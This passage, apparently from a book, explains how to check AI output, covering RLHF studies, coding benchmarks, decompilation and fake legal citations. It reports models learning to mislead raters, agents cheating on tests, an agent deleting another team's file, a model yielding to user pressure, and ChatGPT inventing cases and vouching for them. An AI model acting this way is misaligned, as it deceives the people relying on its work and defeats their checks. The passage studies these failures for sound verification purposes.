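A form check loses most of its value when whoever produces the answer knows or can guess the test and keeps revising until the answer passes. In the earlier example, 90% of outputs are right and a check passes 20% of the wrong ones. If the producer runs the check privately and revises a failing output up to nine times, and each wrong version again has a 20% chance of passing, about 89% of the wrong outputs will eventually pass. An output that passes is then about 91% likely to be right, down from 97.8% and barely above the 90% expected with no check. The person at the end sees only one successful comparison and can't tell how many came before it.

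A person can do this without intending to deceive. Someone who looks for a missing factor of 2 and stops as soon as theory and simulation agree has done much the same thing. The factor may be right, but the agreement doesn't show that it is, because the person chose the factor to make the two agree.

Adjusting an output until it passes is harmless when the check is a certificate, because anything that passes is correct. Anyone who tuned a polynomial map until it passed every test in the Jacobian case would have found a real counterexample. The danger arises when an output can pass a test without being correct. Software agents exploit this when they cheat on the tests meant to grade them.

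### Training on approval

Training can have the same effect as private revision, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the first model to score well with the second. Raters reward answers that look correct to them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affected people's ability to judge. They trained small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a story was right, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output on tasks that the model got wrong both before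 and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their output more often. Their arguments for wrong answers no longer switched sides halfway, as some had before, and the invented evidence was more convincing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so nobody could read a whole one in three minutes, and readers had to rely largely on how the argument looked.

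The programming result is closer to Schwartz's experience. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, even though it had not been trained on those tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that the students looked for, and they were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

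*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, cast doubt on how far the story results apply. It found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story. When the researchers used the full stories and a newer language model in one of the two story settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose.

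Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they dispute that the 2024 experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary training. The increases in the table are therefore poor estimates for other models, but they do show that people with a short time limit can become much worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to get approval from a judge who cannot see the facts.

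Schwartz noticed something similar within a single conversation. If he pressed Claude long enough, it would give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. Each objection from a checker gives the model a little more information about what would satisfy the checker.

### After Millikan

People also fit results to expectations. In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, which he had found by watching tiny charged drops of oil. It was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements rose little by little from Millikan's value until they reached the right one. He thought this happened because physicists looked for errors when they got a number far above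 Millikan's, but looked less hard when their number was close to his.

The historical record is less tidy than the steady climb Feynman described. A leading survey of the physical constants still recommended a value close to Millikan's in 1929, and the correction came in the 1930s, largely from X-ray measurements that did not involve the viscosity of air. But Feynman's explanation requires only that people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones.

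Such people can do harm even when every correction they make is right. Imagine 100 analyses, of which 20 contain a mistake. Ten of the mistakes push the result towards the expected value and ten push it away. If the researchers search only the surprising results and find everything wrong with them, they remove ten mistakes. The other ten all push in the same direction. There are half as many errors as before, but they no longer cancel out, so the average has moved towards what everyone believed at the start. (Psychologists have a name, belief bias, for the related habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.)

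A plot that looks right is an expected result in this sense. When an AI system has adjusted the plot to look right, its bias adds to the checker's, because the system has removed the visible signs of error and the checker sees no reason to search for hidden ones.

### Hiding the answer

Physicists deal with their own part of this problem through blind analysis, hiding the result from themselves until they have settled how to obtain it. Frank Dunnington did this in the 1930s when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he had the machinist set that angle without telling him its exact value. He measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis.

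In modern experiments, a computer usually hides the result from the team. Suppose the data give 1.602 for some quantity. The program adds a hidden random number, say 0.013, and displays 1.615. The team can still look for mistakes by comparing two halves of the data, since both carry the same shift, and by running the analysis on simulated data with a known answer. But it can't see whether its result is close to the published one, so it can't stop looking for that reason. When the team has run all the checks it decided on in advance, it freezes the method, removes the shift and publishes the result, whatever it is. It reports any later change as one made after seeing the answer.

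The same trick works on an AI system that analyses data. When Claude reproduced the vote-by-mail estimates, Hall could have given it a file with 3 percentage points secretly added to turnout wherever a county had the policy. This raises the estimate in that kind of regression by exactly 0.03, so code that computed the estimate from the file would have returned 0.051 instead of the published 0.021. A result of 0.021 would have revealed that the program had copied the published number or worked backwards from it. The trick works only if the agent has no access to the original file, and it would not have found the missing races.

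A theoretical calculation has no data to shift, but a checker can withhold the results it will be compared with. Schwartz's plan had Claude review Catani and Webber's 1997 paper as one of its first tasks, so the coefficients it was supposed to reproduce were in its notes before it derived anything. Claude also ran the simulation that was supposed to test the theory. The check would be more blind if one session derived the formula without seeing the coefficients or the simulation results, and a separate session made the comparison. It would still be imperfect, because the model's training data may have included the paper.

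The checker can then ask for a result that nobody has published. The strong force has three "colours", its version of electric charge, but the theory makes sense for any number of them, so a correct derivation also gives the right coefficients for four or five. The comparison in Schwartz's paper is already a partial version of this check. It splits the second-order result into three parts that depend differently on the number of colours and of quarks, and tests each against the simulation. Adjusting one constant could make the total match, but would be unlikely to make all three parts match.

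Unpublished answers are better still. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, put together with colleagues from results that physicists had obtained but never released. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day. In preliminary results in September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the full set. These models are far more capable than the one Schwartz supervised and would probably make fewer of its mistakes, but a match with an answer they have already seen is no more informative.

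Most users have no unpublished answer to check against, but they can choose problems that leave little room for adjustment. In September, Claude extended a long-running calculation of how particles scatter to a new level of precision (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who had set the challenge, writes in his 4gravitons blog post *It Got to My Field* that the work followed a known recipe, cost about $1,000 and happened to be "particularly easy to verify". He advises anyone who takes on another such problem to talk to its specialists first, partly to have a plan for verifying the result.

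Schwartz has moved the same way with BootLoops, a toolkit he built for exact calculations in many sciences and presents in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). An exact formula is harder to fudge than a curve with a band around it, because a checker can pick any point afterwards and compare the formula's value there with a numerical calculation. However, many of the connections Claude found between fields were correct but not very interesting, and Schwartz needed experts in those fields to steer it towards questions worth answering.

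A hidden comparison also works only once. If the output fails and the checker explains why, the explanation reveals the test to the producer before it makes the next version. Someone who expects several rounds of correction therefore needs several hidden comparisons and should reveal them one at a time.

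## Rebuilt games and patched software

People who rebuild old video games have the finished game to compare their work with, whereas Schwartz had no finished plot to compare with Claude's. A game reaches players as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The source code, which programmers can read, usually stays with the company that made the game and is sometimes lost. Decompilation means working backwards from the machine code to source code that could have produced it. Hobbyists do this to run games on new machines, modify them, or find glitches that let them finish a game faster.

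Reverse engineering even a moderately sized video game used to take years and a number of active contributors, according to Encounter, the online name of the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). By October 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far easier.

### The same program, byte for byte

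In matching decompilation, the strictest kind, a contributor writes source code for one function, a small part of the game that does one job. A compiler translates this code into machine code, with the same settings the original developers used, and another program compares the result with the game's own machine code. If any instruction differs, the contributor changes the source and tries again. Once every function matches, the rebuilt source compiles into the original game, byte for byte.

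The expected form here is the entire machine code of the correct answer. If the rebuilt program's machine code matches, it is the same program as the original and behaves the same way, bugs included. The comparison takes a computer seconds or minutes, and nobody has to read the source code to trust the result. An AI agent can also revise its code and repeat the comparison any number of times. Repeated private revision ruined the evidence from Schwartz's plots, but it does no harm here, because any program that passes behaves like the original.

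The comparison also rejects some code that would work, because two functions that do the same job will not match if their instructions are in a different order. Contributors accept this because otherwise someone would have to read the code to find out whether a difference matters.

A match guarantees much less about the source code. Compiling usually discards names and comments, and many different source texts produce the same instructions, so matching code can be almost unreadable. A contributor could paste the original machine code into the source file as a list of numbers. The result would match perfectly without helping anyone understand the program, so a project has to check separately that contributors have written real source code.

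Matching code can also fail on a different machine. Suppose a game's record for each character begins with three memory addresses, followed by the character's health. On an old console with four-byte addresses, health starts 12 bytes into the record. The source code can refer to it by name or as "the number 12 bytes in", and both versions compile to the same instructions. On a modern PC with eight-byte addresses, health starts 24 bytes in. The version that uses the name still reads the character's health, while the other reads from the middle of an address.

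On 15 October 2026, Encounter announced that decomp.dev was closing. The site has switched off its public index but will keep its records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities*. It dated from 2024 and used progress bars to motivate contributors, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Encounter's complaints were mostly about things that a match does not measure. With AI, Encounter wrote, tracking progress had become "a hollow numbers game". Encounter also complained that while volunteers worked on a game, others raced to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions for other machines. Comparison with the original machine code could not show whether those versions worked well. Encounter still thought AI could speed up the work considerably with guidance and code review.

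### When no original exists

Most people who ask an AI for a program want it because no existing program does the job. They can run the program but may not know whether its output is right. Software researchers call this the test oracle problem, an oracle being a way to tell whether output is correct. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), which calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if working out the right output is too difficult to be practical. This includes programs that people write because they do not know the answer.

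One remedy is to have someone else write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but matching outputs may both be wrong in the same way. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which they ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

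Another remedy is to check the output against something the tester does know about the correct answer. In property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized with their tool QuickCheck in 2000, the tester writes a property that every correct output must have. The tool generates hundreds of random inputs and looks for one where the property fails. If it finds one, it tries to simplify the input so the fault is easier to see.

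For example, the output of a program that sorts numbers must be in order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The table shows what four programs might return for the list 3, 1, 3.

| Program | Output | In order? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Always returns an empty list | (nothing) | Yes | No |
| Returns its input unchanged | 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |
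| Drops repeated items | 1, 3 | Yes | No |

An empty list counts as ordered because no two of its items are in the wrong order. The second program therefore passes the first test on every input, and a tester who checked only the order would never notice the fault.

Together, the two properties leave only one possible output for a list of numbers, so checking them on a list is as good as knowing the answer for that list. It doesn't show whether the program is right on other lists. In the Jacobian case, checking one random point gave strong evidence about every other point, because a wrong polynomial identity fails almost everywhere. But a program may fail only on very long lists, or only on 29 February. A thousand random tests will almost certainly expose a fault that affects 1% of inputs, but they have only about a 1% chance of exposing one that affects one input in 100,000.

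Sometimes a tester cannot judge any single output but knows how two outputs should be related. Testing such a relation is called metamorphic testing, a method that T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. For a route planner, for example, closing a road should never make the shortest route shorter. For a routine that calculates sines of angles in radians, one relation is

sin(π − x) = sin(x).

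The tester can run the routine on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.14, without knowing the sine of either. The outputs should agree, apart from rounding errors. This test catches a routine that mistakes radians for degrees, which returns 0.017 and 0.037, and one that uses the rough approximation x − x³/6, which returns 0.833 and 0.505.

But a routine that always returns zero passes, and so does one that returns twice the right value. A second relation, sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x), catches the doubled values but not the zeros. The known value sin(π/2) = 1 catches the zeros. Even so, a routine that calculates sin(5x) by mistake passes all three tests. The tester can catch it with a limiting case, because the sine of a very small x is almost equal to x, and this routine returns about 5x.

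### Tests that reject correct fixes

Programmers usually test a change by running it on particular cases with known results. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, grades AI models this way. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each, the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, but not the tests used for grading. The model's change must pass tests that fail on the old code, without breaking anything that worked before.

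OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4%). The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

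In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that came from the human's fix and did not appear in the description. A model that fixed the fault but chose another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, the tests for one problem covered three faults in a mathematical function when the description included only one of them.

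Like the byte comparison for games, these tests rejected working code, but here the model was not shown what it had to match. Passing them could also mean that the model had relied on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

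OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have the opposite fault, which is that their tests could let incomplete fixes pass. This was the problem human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

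### Would a maintainer accept it?

A change that passes sound tests may still be unacceptable to the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on this by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

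That adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Experienced reviewers evidently disagree about what is acceptable. Some of the maintainers' objections to the AI's changes concerned style or project conventions, but others were that a change did not solve the problem or broke other code. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

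FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tries to turn a maintainer's judgement into written criteria. Maintainers list faults that would make them reject a change outright, and less serious ones. A change with any disqualifying fault scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds larger tasks and stricter criteria. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, a thorough programmer is expected to fix both.

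| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The scores for Fable and Carbon come from Anthropic's comparison in November, which Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Carbon ran at a lower effort setting than Fable, so the gap between their scores may be a poor measure of how the models differ. Partly satisfactory work earns partial credit, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes.

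Opus and Kimi were about 10 points apart on the older version and are about 28 points apart on the newer one. The easier criteria made the two models look much closer than the harder criteria do, although the larger tasks also contribute to the difference.

Writing the criteria for an acceptable answer was expensive. The developers each spent more than 40 hours on every task they built, which at $100 an hour is over $4,000. By comparison, Fable's average attempt cost $6.72 at one of its settings. The criteria can be reused for every model, but a company that wants one change to its own software would pay for criteria it used only once. The human solution that a project had accepted was often not good enough to serve as a model answer. Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's adopted change in 80% of the tasks, and an AI agent auditing one of those adopted changes found a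 security flaw in it.

### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also satisfy a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the high end with 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

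Gray Swan's definition covers more than interfering with tests. In one run Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Anyone who checked only how much space was free would have approved the result.

These rates alone do not determine what share of passing work is wrong, because that also depends on how often the agent can do the job properly. Suppose an agent does 80 tasks out of 100 correctly and passes the tests on 10 others by cheating. Of the 90 tasks that pass, one in nine is wrong. If the agent never cheated and the tests were otherwise sound, all 80 that passed would be right.

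What agents know about the test affects whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of those agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If agents share a record of their work, catching one bad result therefore gives little assurance about the next.

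### Readers who know the code

Reading the code can reveal cheating and poor design that tests miss, but it takes time. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and the group accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

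These developers knew how code in their projects should look, so they had grounds for rejecting a suggestion. But reading and correcting the code used up some of the time the AI saved. The trial did not count the errors they missed. It also used the much weaker tools of early 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to how long checking takes now.

Beginners often have less to compare the code with. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), James Prather and colleagues observed 21 beginners solving a programming problem with AI tools. All but one finished, so a working program was not enough to tell those who did well from those who struggled. Those who did well had the AI write code they already intended to write, and ignored suggestions that did not fit. Those who struggled were often misled by the suggestions, and some came away thinking they understood more than they did.

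## Court filings with invented case citations

It takes a programmer to judge AI-written code, but anyone can look up whether a court case exists. Lawyers have nevertheless filed hundreds of documents citing cases that an AI system made up. The first such filing to become widely known was in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York. In June 2023, the judge, P. Kevin Castel, described what happened in an *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

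### "Show me more cases"

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine".

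Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot, Castel writes, "complied by making them up". Schwartz never had the full text of any of these decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to that court, signed the filing on 1 March 2023 after reading it for style and grammar but without looking up any of the cases.

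Schwartz did try to confirm some of the cases. He found two through his firm's subscription. He searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, though it is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before or after the filing. He assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to get.

Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of them, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Judge Castel also searched without success and ordered LoDuca to file copies. In April, LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz said that he did not ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real until May, after the judge had threatened sanctions, and that it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

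Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### A citation with the right year and the wrong case

The invented decision's full citation was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It gives the parties, the volume (925), the reporter (F.3d, the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes federal appeals decisions), the page (1339), the court (the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. The form is strict enough that a reader can check some parts against others. For example, volume 925 should contain decisions from about 2019, and a district court's decision should not appear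 in F.3d.

ChatGPT's citations mostly pass such tests. Castel looked up what is really at the places it cited:

| Invented citation | Real decision found there |
|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, 174 F.3d 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
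| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (same volume, page, court and year) |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, 516 F.3d 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |

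He traced nine citations in this way, including six from inside the invented *Varghese* opinion. He gives the real decision's year for eight of them, and ChatGPT had the right year for the volume in all eight. It had the right court in five of the nine.

A language model learns which words and numbers tend to occur together. Citations to volume 925 all give roughly the same year, so the model has many examples of that pairing to learn from. Far fewer texts repeat the arbitrary fact of which case is on page 1339. A model that hasn't learned that fact can still produce a likely combination of airline, court, volume and year.

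The invented opinions were much less convincing than their citations. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a passenger who was denied boarding. *Petersen* cites itself as a precedent. *Varghese* also quotes a real Supreme Court decision on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but the Court issued that decision in January 1999 and the treaty dates from May of that year. Someone who knew the two dates could have rejected the quotation without opening the decision. The polish of the citations was weak evidence that the cases were real, just as polish is weak evidence that a mathematical paper is correct, but the lawyers had little else to go on because they hadn't read the opinions carefully.

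### What each kind of fault costs to find

An *invented case* is the easiest fault to find. CourtListener, a free website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, finds the decision at a given citation in seconds, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A search that finds nothing does not always prove that a case was invented, because some decisions are unpublished or available only by subscription. Neither reason could explain the absence of *Varghese*, because its citation points to a page of the printed *Federal Reporter* that contains a different case.

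Checking a citation requires comparing both the case name and the page. Real decisions begin on the exact pages cited for *Petersen* and *Holliday*, so someone who checked only whether the citation led to a case would accept both. Searching by name would not have exposed *Zicherman*, because the Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 1996, though it has nothing to do with bankruptcy.

An invented quotation attributed to a real case takes longer to detect than an invented case, because the checker has to open the decision and search for the words, allowing for omissions and small copying mistakes.

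A real case that does not support the claim takes the most work to catch, because someone has to read and understand the decision. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes a search in KeyCite, a commercial service that tracks whether decisions are still valid, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Sometimes a glance is enough to catch the mismatch. *Varghese* cites *In re Rimstat* on bankruptcy, but that decision is about punishing lawyers for misconduct.

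Suppose a filing has 20 citations and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. With rough guesses for the time per citation, the checks compare as follows:

| Fault | Check | Time per citation | Cost for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up name and page | 30 seconds | $50 |
| Invented quotation | Search the decision for the words | 2 minutes | $200 |
| Case does not support the claim | Read the decision | 30 minutes | $3,000 |

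Looking up a citation settles whether the case exists, but it is only a consistency check on the legal argument. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings with invented citations, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry for *Mata* records three kinds of fault: ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

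### Why lawyers skip a ten-minute check

The best evidence of why lawyers filed invented citations is what they told judges after getting caught. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected such explanations from court records.

Some lawyers blamed a lack of time. One in Indiana had three days to file and said he was too busy to review his paralegal's draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection failed as a midnight deadline approached, which disrupted their usual checks.

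Most often, though, the lawyers blamed assistants. A lawyer in Florida hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief, then read and filed it without looking at the cases. LoDuca likewise relied on a colleague he had known for more than 25 years. When one person drafts and another signs, each can believe the other has checked the cases.

Others trusted the tool. A lawyer in Louisiana did check her citations, but said she had mistakenly used an AI-assisted research product instead of the ordinary database. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

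The cost of database access matters too, though the evidence is less direct. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices may be less able to afford good databases, but they also dominate the American legal profession, so these shares do not show that their lawyers make the mistake more often. In *Mata*, limited access helps explain why Schwartz used ChatGPT, but he failed to check the results even though he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation.

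All these explanations come from people hoping for a lighter punishment, and blaming a deadline sounds better than admitting indifference. They also leave unclear why anyone would skip such a cheap lookup. If a lawyer who files an invented case and gets caught pays $3,000, a $50 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of that happening is above 1.7%, even before counting the harm to the client. Skipping the check makes financial sense only for someone who thinks an invented case is very unlikely.

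Schwartz went further and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". If that is true, it would also explain why a failed search did not alarm him. By Bayes' rule, someone who assigns an explanation zero probability will still do so after any amount of evidence. Castel did not believe that Schwartz remained unaware of the possibility after reading Avianca's reply.

### Counting decisions, not filings

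*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The American entries show how quickly the number rose. The first column of figures comes from Langham (2026), writing for a state bar association, and the second from a count by the legal data company Vaquill.

| Year | All US entries | US entries involving a lawyer |
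|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 (to 27 July) | 361 (to 12 October) |

Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. A person without a lawyer may not know what a citation should look like, let alone where to look it up.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The worldwide quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, more than halfway through the quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

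That is plausible, but the count is a poor measure of how often lawyers file invented cases. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It omits fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Charlotin finds entries through tips and searches, and American courts are easier to search than most. He began only in April 2025, so increased attention may explain some of the apparent growth.

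Decisions also come long after filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge fined two lawyers over a brief from the previous year. A fall in recorded decisions can therefore reflect what lawyers filed many months earlier. It could also reflect less searching for them. Charlotin has said that keeping up the database is "starting to feel a bit too much", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

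Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Measuring the rate would require checking a whole set of filings, including those that nobody had questioned. Yin (2026) did something similar for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimating that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references.

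### Apologies and penalties in 2026

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained invented and misquoted sources. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the firm's training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Nobody followed these rules for the motion, and the firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors. The opposing law firm found them. With its apology, Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a list of dozens of corrections, many to page references or descriptions of real decisions.

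Courts have tended to punish lawyers more harshly for what they do after someone points out the invented citations. In the case where the Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin, it fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also wrote that an early admission might have reduced the penalty.

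Some lawyers have corrected the form of a filing and left the substance alone. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his quotations did not exist. He removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate account of the cases. In Oregon, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law they had cited them to support. The judge called this a coverup. The payments in that case came to $110,204, the largest sum for any American lawyer in Vaquill's count. A filing corrected in this way would pass a citation check more easily than the original, but its argument would be no better.

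Lawyers also cannot excuse a few fake citations by pointing to the accurate ones. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which a lawyer argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the invented material. If each citation had a 10% chance of being false, a brief with 20 citations would have an 88% chance of containing at least one false citation, and the judge would have to look up all 20 to find every false one.

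A lawyer who doesn't look up citations before filing saves a few minutes but leaves the work to judges and opponents. Courts have begun to make such lawyers pay the opponents who do it. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their invented citations. A New York judge ended a case because of one lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

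### The book that Deloitte cited

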